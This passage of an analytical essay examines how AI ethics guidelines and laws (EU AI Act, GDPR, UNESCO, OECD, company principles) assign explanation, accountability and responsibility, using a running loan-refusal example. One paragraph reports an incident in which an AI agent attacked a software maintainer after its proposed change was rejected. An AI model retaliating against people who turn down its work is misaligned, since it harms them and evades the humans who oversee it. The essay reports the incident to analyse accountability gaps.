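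A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers the data firm. A lender that refuses credit because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors, which the agency must normally investigate within 30 days. Neither law entitles her to have a person at the bank reconsider the application. But she could probably find the false debt by using her rights under both laws, even though neither refers to AI.

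California's newer regulations took effect on 1 January 2026 and cover automated decision-making more broadly. They apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education and lending. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements on automated decisions. A business must notify people beforehand and, on request, explain the system's logic and the outcome in their case. It must also let them opt out unless an exception applies, such as when it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

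Many bank customers will not benefit, because California's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers. The rules also define the technology narrowly, so a company can avoid these duties by involving a person who understands the output, considers other information and has authority to change the result. This encourages companies to involve a person before the decision, whereas an appeal involves one afterwards. Someone whose application a person has properly considered therefore gets no explanation under these rules.

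### A guideline clause beside Article 86

UNESCO's clause on reasons and submissions is a fair choice for comparison because it is one of the more precise clauses in any major guideline.

| Question | UNESCO's clause | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | The company or public institution, with a designated member of staff to receive submissions | The deployer |
| What must that party do? | Give access to the reasons, and let someone review and correct the decision | Explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
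| To whom? | People whose rights and freedoms the decision affects | The person subject to the decision, if she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| When? | No deadline | After a significant decision based on a listed high-risk system; no deadline |
| What follows from a breach? | Nothing | A complaint to a regulator and penalties under national law; no fine set specifically for this article |

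Article 86 of the EU AI Act is clearer than UNESCO's clause about who must explain a decision. "The company" in UNESCO's clause could be the bank or the scoring company, while "deployer" in Article 86 usually means the bank. Article 86 is also clearer about which decisions are covered, because Annex III lists them.

The difference in consequences is smaller than one might expect. The AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching certain listed provisions, but Article 86 is not among them. Member states must still provide penalties for any infringement, so a bank that ignores a request for an explanation could face one, but its size depends on national law. An applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account but need not get her an answer. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches of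 the Act, but this is a slow route for someone disputing a single loan decision.

UNESCO's clause is better than Article 86 in one respect, because it offers a review by someone who can correct the decision. A bank that followed the clause voluntarily would do more for the applicant than one that did the minimum under Article 86, but she could not make the bank follow it.

Neither text sets a deadline. A bank that replied after a year would defeat the purpose of both, but under Article 86 the applicant would have to argue that such a late explanation was not meaningful. Regulation B avoids that argument by setting a 30-day deadline.

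### Whether an explanation is any use without a power to contest

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale doubted that a right to an explanation was the remedy people needed. Like Ananny and Crawford, they worried that it would shift work onto individuals, and they warned that explanations may give people a false sense of control. They suggested relying more on other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to have data erased and the duty to assess risks before using a system.

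CK's case supports much of this. She fought for years over a €10 contract, and an explanation alone would not have got her the contract. The objection also applies to Article 86. If the bank truthfully tells the applicant that it refused her because she has spent only three years in her job, she can't change that, and the article gives her no way to argue that the rule is unfair.

The CJEU justified the right to an explanation on the ground that a person needs reasons before she can contest a decision. An applicant who doesn't know that the bank wrongly recorded a debt of 16,800 can only repeat that she deserves the loan, and a reviewer looking at the same figure will probably refuse her again. Once she has an explanation, she can ask the bank to correct the record, which may settle the matter without a formal appeal.

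But the reply shows only that people often need reasons to make a good challenge, and there are exceptions. A bank could let any refused applicant submit fresh documents and have an officer make a new decision without looking at the score. Her payslips and loan statements would then expose the mistake even if nobody had explained the first decision, though such reviewers might not catch errors reliably. An explanation could also help the applicant in ways other than contesting the decision. She might use it to improve her chances with another lender, or discover grounds for a discrimination claim that no internal appeal would have revealed.

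The case for requiring both is therefore strong, and the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive do so for many lending decisions. But they don't guarantee that the organisation that can explain a decision can also change it. If the score counts as the automated decision, the applicant contests it with the scoring company, which can correct her score to 40 but can't lend to her.

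## What accountability and responsibility mean

A bank that tells a loan applicant why it refused them has explained its decision, but it may still not be accountable for it. It is accountable only if someone is entitled to question its reasons and judge the decision, and the bank can face consequences as a result. Responsibility is a looser term that can refer to whoever caused the refusal, whoever had the job of getting the decision right, whoever must compensate for the harm, or whoever deserves the blame. In the loan case, these are not all the same party.

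### Accountability needs a forum

Many writers on AI take their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or an audit office.

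He chose this narrow definition because looser use had made the word a "dustbin filled with good intentions". Calling an organisation accountable in the loose sense merely praises it as open, fair or well run, whereas an observer can check whether the relationship in the narrow definition exists. A bank that publishes its scoring formula is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular forum has to examine the formula. Consulting customers before buying the software does not make the bank accountable either, because an actor accounts for its conduct afterwards.

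Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some would use the term even if the forum could only question and judge the actor. Bovens includes consequences because without them the actor is just supplying information. He avoids the word "sanction", however, because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still secure redress. The consequences can also come from someone other than the forum.

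The applicant can question the bank and judge its answer, but she needs a regulator or a court to impose anything on it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes how people affected by AI claim the standing of a forum by demanding explanations or remedies, and how organisations may comply, negotiate, deflect or refuse. OQ claimed that standing when she wrote to SCHUFA. It deflected her request by referring her to the lenders, and only the courts could make it answer.

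In Bovens's model, accountability requires a forum that can judge the reasons for a decision, which the five questions in the first section do not require. If a regulator could fine a bank only for failing to send refused applicants its reasons within 14 days, the bank could send every letter on time and still be accountable to nobody for its decisions. The regulator could not punish the bank even if a letter admitted that the bank had marked an applicant down for her postcode.

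*LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, holds that accountability exists only when five elements are present: an actor, a forum, a process, standards and implications. A company that promises to "be accountable for our AI" names only the actor. A fuller version might be: "The bank must justify any refusal to the financial ombudsman, who can question its staff, decide whether the refusal was fair and order a new decision." The ombudsman would still need a standard of fairness to apply.

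Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds a complete accountability arrangement in Magna Carta. Under the 1215 charter, the English barons were to elect 25 of their number as a forum, rather than settle for the king's promise to respect their liberties. Any four of the 25 could bring a complaint to the king and demand immediate redress, and the 25 could use force if he ignored them.

A company might reply that it has no need to name a forum because courts and regulators already exist. That is often true, but then the law makes the company accountable and the promise adds nothing. It also leaves the company free to decide which forum it had in mind. Bovens distinguishes five kinds, which apply different standards:

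- political forums, such as parliaments and voters
- legal forums, meaning courts
- administrative forums, such as auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen
- professional forums, such as disciplinary tribunals
- social forums, such as interest groups and customers.

A court would ask whether the refusal was lawful, while a consumer group might ask whether it was fair. A bank that answered only to a panel of its own customers could call itself accountable, although such panels often have no power to impose any consequences.

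### Four senses of responsibility

According to Bovens, French, German, Spanish and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from responsibility, which may explain some of the overlap between the two words in international guidelines. But "responsibility" has several meanings even in English. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing four meanings of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O".

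- **Causal responsibility:** A helped to bring O about.
- **Role responsibility:** A has a task, a moral duty or a legal duty concerning O.
- **Liability:** the law can punish A for O or make A pay compensation. For negligence, A must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused a harm that the duty was meant to prevent.
- **Moral responsibility:** O is A's doing, because A caused it, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the result. A deserves blame if A also fell short of a moral duty or of the care people owe one another.

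Porter and colleagues call this last condition "moral accountability", but it involves no forum, so "blame" is a clearer word for it here.

We can apply these senses to the loan, where the data firm recorded a false debt and the applicant paid extra interest when she borrowed elsewhere. Suppose also that the loan officer saw only the score.

| Party | Cause of the refusal? | Role | Liable for the extra interest? | To blame? |
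|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data firm | Yes, it supplied the false debt | Keep accurate records | Possibly, if it owed her a duty of care | Yes, if it skipped reasonable checks |
| Scoring company | Yes, it chose the weights and produced the score | Produce sound scores | Possibly, if it had a duty to check its data | For unfair weights; for the debt only if it had reason to doubt it |
| Bank | Yes, it set the cut-off and refused her | Decide applications fairly | Possibly, if it breached a duty of its own | Yes, if it set up a review that could not catch errors |
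| Loan officer | Yes, she confirmed the refusal | Review the score | Unlikely; a claimant would normally pursue her employer | Hardly, since she could not have known |
| Scoring software | Yes, it calculated the score | A task, but no duty | No | No |

The first column is the least informative because it includes everyone. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. By that test, the applicant's three years in her job also caused the refusal, since with nine years she would have scored 40 despite the false debt, but nobody would blame her for that. Being a cause is necessary but not sufficient for either liability or moral responsibility.

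Role responsibility is easy to assign badly. Porter and colleagues say a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The loan officer's role is clear but not achievable, because nobody can detect a false debt from a score. If the bank also rewards her for speed, the role conflicts with her other duties.

The last person to touch an automated decision is the one others are most likely to blame. Researchers call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. In the 2018 Uber case, prosecutors charged only the safety driver, not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been negligent, but investigators also documented engineering failures.

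When several people share in a decision, a forum has to choose whom to hold to account. Bovens describes four strategies: the forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member, or each member in proportion to what he or she did. The first is the simplest and the last is the fairest. These strategies were designed for a single organisation, but the loan involves three.

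Porter and colleagues' framework does not help with that problem, because it connects an actor to an event and, as they acknowledge, does not directly include the people to whom the actor is responsible. A guideline would need both the framework's four senses of responsibility, to clarify what a party is responsible for and how, and Bovens's model, to identify who can hold that party to account.

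### Accountability in public administration

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, divide accountability into responsibility for a decision, answerability, and exposure to sanctions. Scholars agree less about including sanctions. Answerability requires that the decision-maker be able and willing to reveal the reasons for the decision, and that someone else be entitled to request them.

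They attribute problems with AI mainly to delegation rather than to opaque models. A person who gives a task to software they understand and control remains answerable for the result. This may not hold when responsibility is spread across an organisation, when someone else imposes the software or its goals, or when the user does not understand the software.

In Loi and Spielkamp's example, a personnel officer ranks job applicants with software that she was poorly trained to use and has no time to work without. If a rejected applicant asks why, she can truthfully reply that the rating seemed the best guide available. That answer should satisfy nobody, but blaming her would not make the decision any more accountable. The managers who chose the software and the company that designed it should also have to answer for the decision. If only the user has to answer, they argue, the public gets answerability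 only in form.

An auditor can ask the questions on the public's behalf if the auditor is entitled to truthful answers and somebody, perhaps a court, can punish a refusal. This would suit a scoring company that wants to protect its weights, because an auditor could inspect them in confidence.

Loi and Spielkamp examined 16 public-sector guidelines, chosen from the 172 in an inventory kept by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. The guidelines were clearest about identifying the people in charge. They dealt with answerability mostly indirectly, through clauses on contesting decisions, and were even less clear about sanctions. Much of what they placed under accountability was internal control, such as documentation, testing and risk assessment. An agency could do all of this well even if no one outside it had a right to see the results. The guidelines also rarely distinguished the entitlements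 that public scrutiny requires from those that auditing requires, and often did not explain why accountability matters.

One researcher coded the texts, all from 2021 or earlier, so this is evidence of a pattern rather than a measurement. It does fit the results of Fjeld and colleagues, who found far fewer mentions of appeals or remedies than of accountability.

Loi and Spielkamp give two reasons why accountability matters. The first is that officials may behave better if they expect to be questioned, although the evidence for this is mixed. The second is that citizens of a democracy are entitled to question those who govern them, whether or not decisions improve. Suppose a software company built better principles into a government's system than the government had requested. People might be better off, but they would no longer be governing themselves. The second reason applies to a benefits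 agency but not to a private bank.

### Whether assigning responsibility settles anything

The philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs doubts that "responsibility" is a useful word here. His paper *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* makes its argument in five steps, according to Rigley's (2022) summary of the same name.

1. In ordinary use, a responsible person is one who has to justify her actions to someone else, as a defendant does to a judge. Praise, blame and liability all depend on her being able to do so.
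2. A machine cannot justify anything. It can at most report what caused its output, and the output is not an action, because the machine has no beliefs or desires.
3. No single human can justify the whole result, because many designers, engineers and managers contributed to it.
4. These people cannot answer as a group either, since only their involvement with the same product connects them.
5. The question "Who is responsible?" therefore has no good answer, whereas narrower questions about each person's duties, blame and liability do.

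Heinrichs concludes that ethicists should ask the narrower questions from the start. The loan table supports him, since we could fill in each column but could not name one responsible party.

The third step can be challenged, however, because someone can answer for a result without having produced every part of it. Ministers answer to parliament for work they never saw. A bank could likewise answer for a refusal based on another firm's data, then recover its costs from that firm.

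There is also a practical reason why somebody needs to be responsible for the whole decision, and to put it right even when nobody is to blame. If each company has only its own narrow duties, all of them might perform those duties and still leave the false debt in the file. The data firm may have run every reasonable check, the scoring company may have had no cause for doubt, and the bank may have sent its letter on time.

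Heinrichs could accept this and call it one more specific duty. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to keep the word "responsibility". In *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, Himmelreich and Köhler (2022) treat disputes over responsibility for AI as partly about what the concept should contain, which suggests improving it rather than dropping it. Either way, a guideline that only calls a company "responsible for its AI" doesn't specify what the company should do.

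### Whether an AI system could itself be accountable

Rigley objects to the second step instead, because Heinrichs may underestimate what AI systems will become. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr writes that some public figures already speak as if the technology were responsible for what it produces. He considers this dangerous because it helps the makers of AI avoid responsibility.

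Porter and colleagues allow AI systems only two of the four senses of responsibility, causal responsibility and the task part of role responsibility. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so AI systems cannot have legal duties or be liable. Porter and colleagues also deny that AI systems are moral agents, arguing that they cannot choose to act differently. That reason is debatable, especially for systems that weigh options and decline requests, but the legal point does not depend on it.

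Bovens's definition is a fairer test because it concerns what an actor does in front of a forum rather than what goes on inside the actor. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what software would need to take part in this process. They divide it into three phases: the actor gives information, the actor and the forum debate it, and the forum reaches a judgement and may order a remedy.

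They illustrate this with an imaginary earthquake. A delivery robot arrives hours late because of an obstacle that was not on its map, and the human operator asks why it did not request a new mapping flight. The robot replies that its rules permit a request only when the map is at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots and sends a drone with the supplies. When another order from the operator later causes drones to fail, a supervisor calls the operator to account as well.

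For the loan, a machine that answered for the refusal would have to do the following.

| Requirement | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Keep a record | Store her figures, the source of each one, and the formula and cut-off used that day |
| Give an account that suits the questioner | Tell her that she was 12 points short with a recorded debt of 16,800 |
| Answer follow-up questions | Work out that with a debt of 6,720 she would have scored 40 and passed |
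| Justify the decision | Defend counting years in a job against her |
| Respond to the judgement | Correct the debt, recalculate the score and look for the same error in other files |
| Face consequences | Lose something if the forum finds against it |

Ordinary software could meet the first three requirements for a formula this simple. They are much harder to meet for an opaque model, whose stated reasons may be false. The unsolved problems that Cranefield and Oren list include what to record and how to condense it. The fourth requirement is harder still, because the software could only repeat a defence of weights that the scoring company chose. The fifth is feasible if people give the machine the authority to change its records.

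The last requirement is the main obstacle. The operator changed the robot's rules, but the robot lost nothing. Changing the rules may be enough if accountability exists to improve future conduct, which is Cranefield and Oren's main interest. Kun also regards better future conduct as the goal, but he treats updating an AI system as separate from sanctioning, and holds that there is no accountability without sanctions. He therefore expects a responsible party to answer the forum's questions about the AI.

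*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) compares being accountable to being a company director. Skill alone does not make someone a director. An institution has to appoint them, and it appoints people it expects to be able to perform the role. The paper argues that AI systems cannot perform the role of an accountable actor because nobody can sue them, imprison them or make them feel remorse.

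Nobody can imprison a company or an AI system, or make either feel remorse. The law can still hold a company to account because it has money to lose, and owners and managers who mind losing it. A legislature could give an AI system legal personality and a fund to pay claims, and the applicant might then get her extra interest back. But the loss would still fall on whoever had paid into the fund, and they, rather than the software, would have a reason to prevent the next mistake.

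Treating the machine as the accountable party can also leave a victim with nobody to pursue. Nguyen and colleagues studied an incident involving OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. One agent attacked the volunteer maintainer of a software project after its proposed change was rejected. The agent had a human-like identity and the maintainer could see that it had attacked him, but he had nobody to hold to account because nobody could identify the person operating it.

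The paper describes accountability in such arrangements as unachievable "regardless of effort", but that is true only while the arrangement stays the same. A platform could require every agent to have a registered human or corporate operator. The agent could then supply the records and answer questions, and the operator would have to justify the agent's actions and bear the consequences.

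## Whom the guidelines name as answerable

An applicant can hold someone to account under a guideline only if she can tell whom it binds. Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Agents, Explicit Obligations*, analysed the grammar of 87 operational guidelines to find out whom they bind. They picked out words that express a norm, worked out how each one functions in its sentence, and recorded who was supposed to act. They found 11 kinds of agent across 6,935 statements, most often deployers, developers and AI systems.

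However, the guidelines overwhelmingly implied this agency for developers and deployers instead of stating it. The tasks they gave these two groups were also more often normative than descriptive, so a reader tends to learn what should happen but has to work out who should do it. In the loan case, the bank and the scoring company could each read such a guideline as addressed to the other.

### How a sentence loses its agent

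The study used transitivity analysis, a method that grew out of the linguist Michael Halliday's work. The analyst identifies the process in a clause, usually the verb, and lists the participants. In a material process someone acts, in a mental process someone knows or judges, and in a verbal process someone speaks (Poudyal, 2026, *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*). Knowing the type of process makes a missing participant easy to spot, because an action needs someone to perform it.

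For example, the EU expert group's clause on redress for unjust harm reads: "accessible mechanisms should be foreseen that ensure adequate redress".

| Words | Process | Participant named | Participant left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "should be foreseen" | Planning something in advance | The mechanisms, as the thing planned | Whoever must plan them |
| "ensure" | Bringing something about | The mechanisms, as the actor | The people who would run them |
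| "redress" | Putting a wrong right, expressed as a noun | None | Whoever must put it right, and for whom |

None of the three mentions a person or organisation. If it named those involved, the sentence might read, "A deployer should set up an office that compensates anyone the deployer has wrongly refused."

In *The representation of social actors*, the linguist van Leeuwen distinguishes two ways of leaving someone out of a text. In suppression, the text never refers to the missing party. In backgrounding, the party appears elsewhere in the text, and readers can infer who it is "with reasonable (though never total) certainty". The redress sentence is a case of backgrounding, because the expert group elsewhere asks developers to build its requirements into their design process and deployers to make sure that the systems they use meet them. A careful reader would probably conclude that the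 bank must provide redress, although the duty could also fall on the scoring company.

Suppression, where a text never mentions who performs an action, does more damage. Van Leeuwen analyses an Australian newspaper article that cited surveys on immigration without identifying who had conducted them, so readers had one less way to challenge the results. An applicant faces the same difficulty when a guideline calls for "appropriate review" without mentioning any organisation that might carry it out.

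English also lets a writer drop the person who benefits from an action. In the same article, a Japanese police agency apologises for an offensive memo, but readers don't learn to whom. "Reasons should be given" omits both the bank and the applicant, so it leaves two of the five questions unanswered.

If a guideline never mentions data suppliers or anything they do, analysing its sentences will not reveal the omission. Van Leeuwen notes that such an exclusion becomes visible only when someone compares several texts. A reader could easily overlook the data firm in the loan case for this reason.

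### Whether an implied agent matters

A document need not name who should act if its readers already know. A manual for programmers, for example, need not begin every sentence with "programmers should". Jobin and colleagues found three documents written specifically for developers or designers, ten for the public sector and five for the private sector. An unstated agent may be clear in documents like these, but it is much less clear in the many that address several groups at once. The figure for implied agency would be more informative if it were broken down by audience.

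Griffin and colleagues go further, arguing that the trouble starts with how guideline writers think about ethical agency. They see this as a deeper problem than the usual one raised about guidelines, that practitioners struggle to turn principles into practice. They may be right, but grammar alone is weak evidence for their argument, because the passive is standard in official prose and committees often use it to avoid arguing about who should do the work. Poudyal observes that frequencies in this kind of research establish a pattern but don't reveal the motive behind it.

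Whatever the motive, the omission can affect how developers see themselves. Tricia Griffin, who teaches AI ethics at Maastricht University, interviewed more than 40 senior AI developers for her doctorate. In the university's *AI's moral architects*, she describes people who recognise that they face moral dilemmas but often lack the tools or support to resolve them. Each contributes a small part of a product, which makes it easier to go along with the rest. iHub's seminar notice *Unveiling the Ethical Agency of AI Developers* (2026) mentions the excuses developers use to avoid responsibility, and claims that guideline writers hide developers' agency through backgrounding and suppression.

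Griffin would leave legal responsibility with the deploying companies or their chief executives rather than hold individual programmers responsible for every failure, but she expects developers to account for the choices they make. Her example is the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over it in 2021. Someone had set the parameters that made single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names look suspicious, yet Griffin complains that the public debate never included the developers.

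The scandal supports only part of her case. Ministers answered to parliament, and the officials who commissioned the software may have specified what it should look for. A programmer's testimony would still have helped, because the programmer could have explained which choices were her own and which she was told to make. Testimony from the scoring company would help in the loan case too, because someone there decided that each year in a job was worth two points, and perhaps nobody at the bank knows why.

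AI systems are third among the agents that guidelines name most often. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, warn that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are "agentic", since this can shift blame from the company to the model. But naming a system as the actor does not always shift blame. "The system should give reasons" may be shorthand for "the developer should build a system that gives reasons", and a reader who knows the convention will blame the developer if the system gives none.

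Poudyal found the same difference between who acts and who is answerable in the titles and abstracts of 366 academic papers on generative AI in higher education. AI was the most frequently named actor, with 2,050 mentions, while providers and developers had 25. No sentence made AI responsible for anything, and the only one that linked AI with accountability denied that AI is accountable. The phrases "responsible AI" and "responsible GenAI" appeared 83 times. In these phrases, "responsible" describes a product, so a writer can use them without saying who is responsible.

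### Which parties earlier surveys found

Jobin and colleagues found that the parties guidelines name as responsible include developers, designers, institutions and industry. The guidelines differed on whether AI could be accountable in the way a human is, or whether humans must always bear ultimate responsibility.

Two documents on their list show how widely the positions differ. The *Principles of robotics*, from a British research council, state that "humans, not robots, are responsible agents" and that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot. The last article of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's ethical guidelines requires AI itself to follow the same rules as the organization's members if it is to become a member or quasi-member of society. The human members keep their own duties under this article, but the organization has no obvious way to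 discipline an AI.

Other documents surveyed by the same team recommend settling responsibility and legal liability in advance, by contract if possible. That would help the bank recover its costs from the scoring company, but it would do little for the applicant, who is not a party to the contract and probably can't read it.

Corrêa and colleagues define the accountability principle in their 200 documents as a demand that developers and deployers comply with regulators and answer for the impact of their technologies. They based their definitions partly on phrases that recurred in the documents. This summary appears clearer than many of the sentences behind it, since it names the actors and a forum, the regulators. Some documents in the sample also put responsibility on the algorithm or on users, who in the loan case would be the loan officers.

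Fjeld and colleagues' theme of professional responsibility covers principles addressed to the people who design, develop or deploy AI, such as designing systems responsibly and considering their long-term effects. This theme partly provides what Griffin wants. But a guideline can say that engineers should be careful without giving anyone outside the company the right to ask whether they were.

Professional bodies can also address organisations. In 2017 the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, stated that institutions should be responsible for "decisions made by the algorithms that they use", even when they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms reached their results. Few guidelines would do more to help the applicant establish who must answer. The bank used the algorithm, so under this statement it could not send her to the scoring company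 the way SCHUFA sent OQ to the lenders. The statement does not specify who should hold the bank responsible, or how.

The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, as quoted in *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, says that "designers, developers, and deployers" should provide plain-language documentation, including notice of "the individual or organization responsible". An applicant who received that notice would know whom to approach. But all three groups share the duty to send it, so each could assume that another had done so. *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence* objects that broad principles written without local involvement can signal good intentions while leaving users with a disproportionate share of the burden. The notice could burden applicants in this way if a bank published it on a website and left them to find it.

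### Six accountability clauses

The major guidelines cover accountability and explanation in separate clauses. Under the OECD's principle, AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles, according to their roles and the context. The 2024 revision added a duty to keep data, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can analyse the system's outputs and respond to inquiries. In the loan case, someone should be able to use that record to trace the refusal to the false debt. The principle does not specify whose inquiries should be answered.

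Guidelines usually leave terms such as "accountability" and "liability" undefined, but the OECD's commentary explains both. It reserves "liability" for adverse legal consequences, and describes accountability as an expectation that organisations or individuals can explain why they acted as they did and, after a bad outcome, take steps to ensure a better one in future. A bank could meet this expectation by correcting its procedures for the next applicant without doing anything for the current one.

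UNESCO's Recommendation says governments should ensure that responsibility for any stage of an AI system's life cycle can always be traced to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". It also says that ethical responsibility and liability for decisions based "in any way" on an AI system should ultimately fall on AI actors, according to their roles. Because of the words "in any way", the bank could not escape responsibility by pointing out that a loan officer had confirmed the refusal. But that wording doesn't specify how to divide responsibility among the bank, the scoring company and the data firm.

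The EU expert group makes accountability the last of its seven requirements and divides it into auditability, the reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs and redress. The part on trade-offs makes the decision-maker accountable for how it balances competing requirements. The requirement as a whole calls for "mechanisms" to ensure responsibility, without specifying who must create them. An earlier passage on fairness is more useful to an applicant because it states that, for people to be able to contest a decision, "the entity accountable for the decision must be identifiable", although the group left organisations to identify that entity themselves.

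The Montreal Declaration for responsible AI, published in 2018, came out of a process launched by the Université de Montréal. Under its principle of responsibility, only human beings can be held responsible for decisions that follow from an AI system's recommendations. A human should also make the final decision, where time and circumstances permit, whenever it affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation. Read literally, these two provisions would make a loan officer responsible for a loan decision but not the bank, since a bank is not a human being. UNESCO avoids this by allowing legal entities to be held responsible as well.

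Smart Dubai, then the emirate's digital government office, divides accountability among those who design, develop and deploy a system. It also says systems should have built-in procedures for "users" to challenge significant decisions. The accompanying guidelines are clearer on this point, because they call the people whom decisions concern "AI subjects" and recommend that the organisations operating the systems give them a way to challenge a specific decision. The applicant is an AI subject and the bank is an operator, so these guidelines, at least, identify the bank as the party she can write to.

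The table below applies the five questions to these clauses and to ALTAI, the EU expert group's self-assessment checklist.

| Text | Who? | Must do what? | To whom? | When? | What follows from a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI actors, by role | Keep systems working properly, respect the principles, keep decisions traceable | Not stated; "inquiry" has no named source | Throughout the life cycle | Nothing |
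| UNESCO | AI actors, by role; governments must make attribution possible | Bear responsibility and liability; submit to oversight and audit | Not stated | Throughout the life cycle | Left to national law |
| EU expert group | Not named in the clause; developers and deployers by inference | Arrange audits, reporting and redress | People who suffer unjust harm, by inference | Before and after deployment; redress after harm | Nothing |
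| ALTAI | "You", the organisation | Consider questions about audit, risk and redress | Nobody outside has to see the answers | No fixed time | Nothing |
| Montreal Declaration | Human beings | Make the final decision and take responsibility for it | Not stated | When a decision affects life, quality of life or reputation | Nothing specified |
| Smart Dubai | Designers, developers and deployers; operators for challenges | Reduce risks; provide a way to challenge decisions | "Users", or "AI subjects" in the longer text | After a significant decision | Nothing |

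The "who" column is fuller than the study of 6,935 statements might suggest, because that study covered whole guidelines, while the table covers only the clauses most likely to name somebody. The emptiest columns are those for the recipient and the consequence. Most of these texts make an organisation (Bovens's "actor") accountable for something, but don't identify anyone it must answer to (his "forum").

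### Ruling out the machine and excusing the developer

The clauses firmly reject holding the AI system itself answerable. Smart Dubai states that accountability "lies not with the system itself". UNESCO says nothing can replace ultimate human responsibility and advises governments against giving AI systems legal personality. The Montreal Declaration limits responsibility to humans. If the bank told the applicant in writing that "the algorithm decided", it would be acting against all three.

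Ruling out the machine as answerable prevents people from blaming it, but does not identify which person must answer. If a system causes damage but is "proven to be reliable" and people used it as intended, the Montreal Declaration even considers it unreasonable to blame those involved in its development or use.

Suppose the scoring formula predicts defaults well and the bank used it as the scoring company intended, but the refusal rested on a false debt. Under the Declaration, the applicant should not blame the scoring company or the bank. The same clause also excuses the data firm if supplying data counts as taking part in the system's development or use. Otherwise, she could blame it.

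The provision has a reasonable basis, since blame normally requires some fault and even a careful developer can't prevent every error. But it doesn't specify who must prove that the system is reliable, whether reliability on average is enough when the system failed in the case at issue, or who should repair the damage when nobody deserves blame. A company could quote the clause as if being blameless also freed it from any duty to put things right.

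### From a checklist to assigned tasks

ALTAI is more practical than the principles behind it because it addresses an organisation directly. Its accountability section asks whether "you" have made the system auditable by independent third parties, considered an ethics review board, and set up a process for suppliers, users and others to report risks or biases. For systems that can adversely affect individuals, it also asks whether the design includes mechanisms for redress.

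These are sensible questions, but an organisation can answer no to all of them and carry on. The word "you" also refers to several people, since the expert group recommends that a mixed team complete the list, including developers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers. For redress, the bank's lawyers might assume that the developers had built an appeals function, while the developers assumed that the lawyers had written a complaints procedure.

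The expert group's 2019 guidelines, which contained a pilot version of the checklist, suggested one possible way to divide the work among an organisation's own staff. The product development team would complete the assessment, quality assurance staff would escalate unsatisfactory results, the procurement department would check products bought from outside, and senior management would approve the outcome. At the bank, procurement staff would be responsible for asking the scoring company where its data came from.

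*Principles for Accountable Algorithms*, a shorter document published in 2016 by researchers connected with the FATML (fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning) workshops, does better on both counts. It asks organisations to provide "externally visible avenues of redress" and to designate an internal role responsible for timely remedies. An accompanying template for a social impact statement asks who is responsible if the product harms users, how people can report harm, and who has the power to change the system before and after launch.

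In the case of the false debt, the bank could answer ALTAI's question about redress with "yes, we have a complaints process". To complete the FATML statement, it would have to name the post responsible for handling the complaint and the post with authority to order a correction. If the second post is at the scoring company, the bank would find this out before refusing anyone. Although the FATML text sets no penalty and its template refers to harm to "users", an organisation could put the answers on a refusal letter.

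### Company principles

Company guidelines can more easily name who is answerable, because "we" can refer to a single organisation. In its 2018 principles, under the heading "Be accountable to people", Google promised to design systems that provide "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". This identifies Google as the actor and "people", a very broad group, as the forum. It doesn't specify who would hear an appeal, and if a bank built its scoring on Google's software, the promise would bind Google but not the bank.

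In February 2025 Google replaced these principles with a shorter set that omits the heading about accountability to people and the reference to appeal. The new text refers to human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms that align with user goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Feedback is weaker than an appeal because a company can read a complaint without reconsidering its decision.

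Microsoft's corresponding principle is that "people should be accountable for AI systems". This rules out holding the machine accountable, but doesn't specify which people are accountable or to whom. Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, is more specific. The 2022 version requires product teams to assess a system's impact and to identify who is responsible for operating, overseeing and controlling it. Someone inside Microsoft therefore has a named duty, but an outsider who reads the principle cannot tell who that is, and the Standard does not make that person answerable to outsiders.

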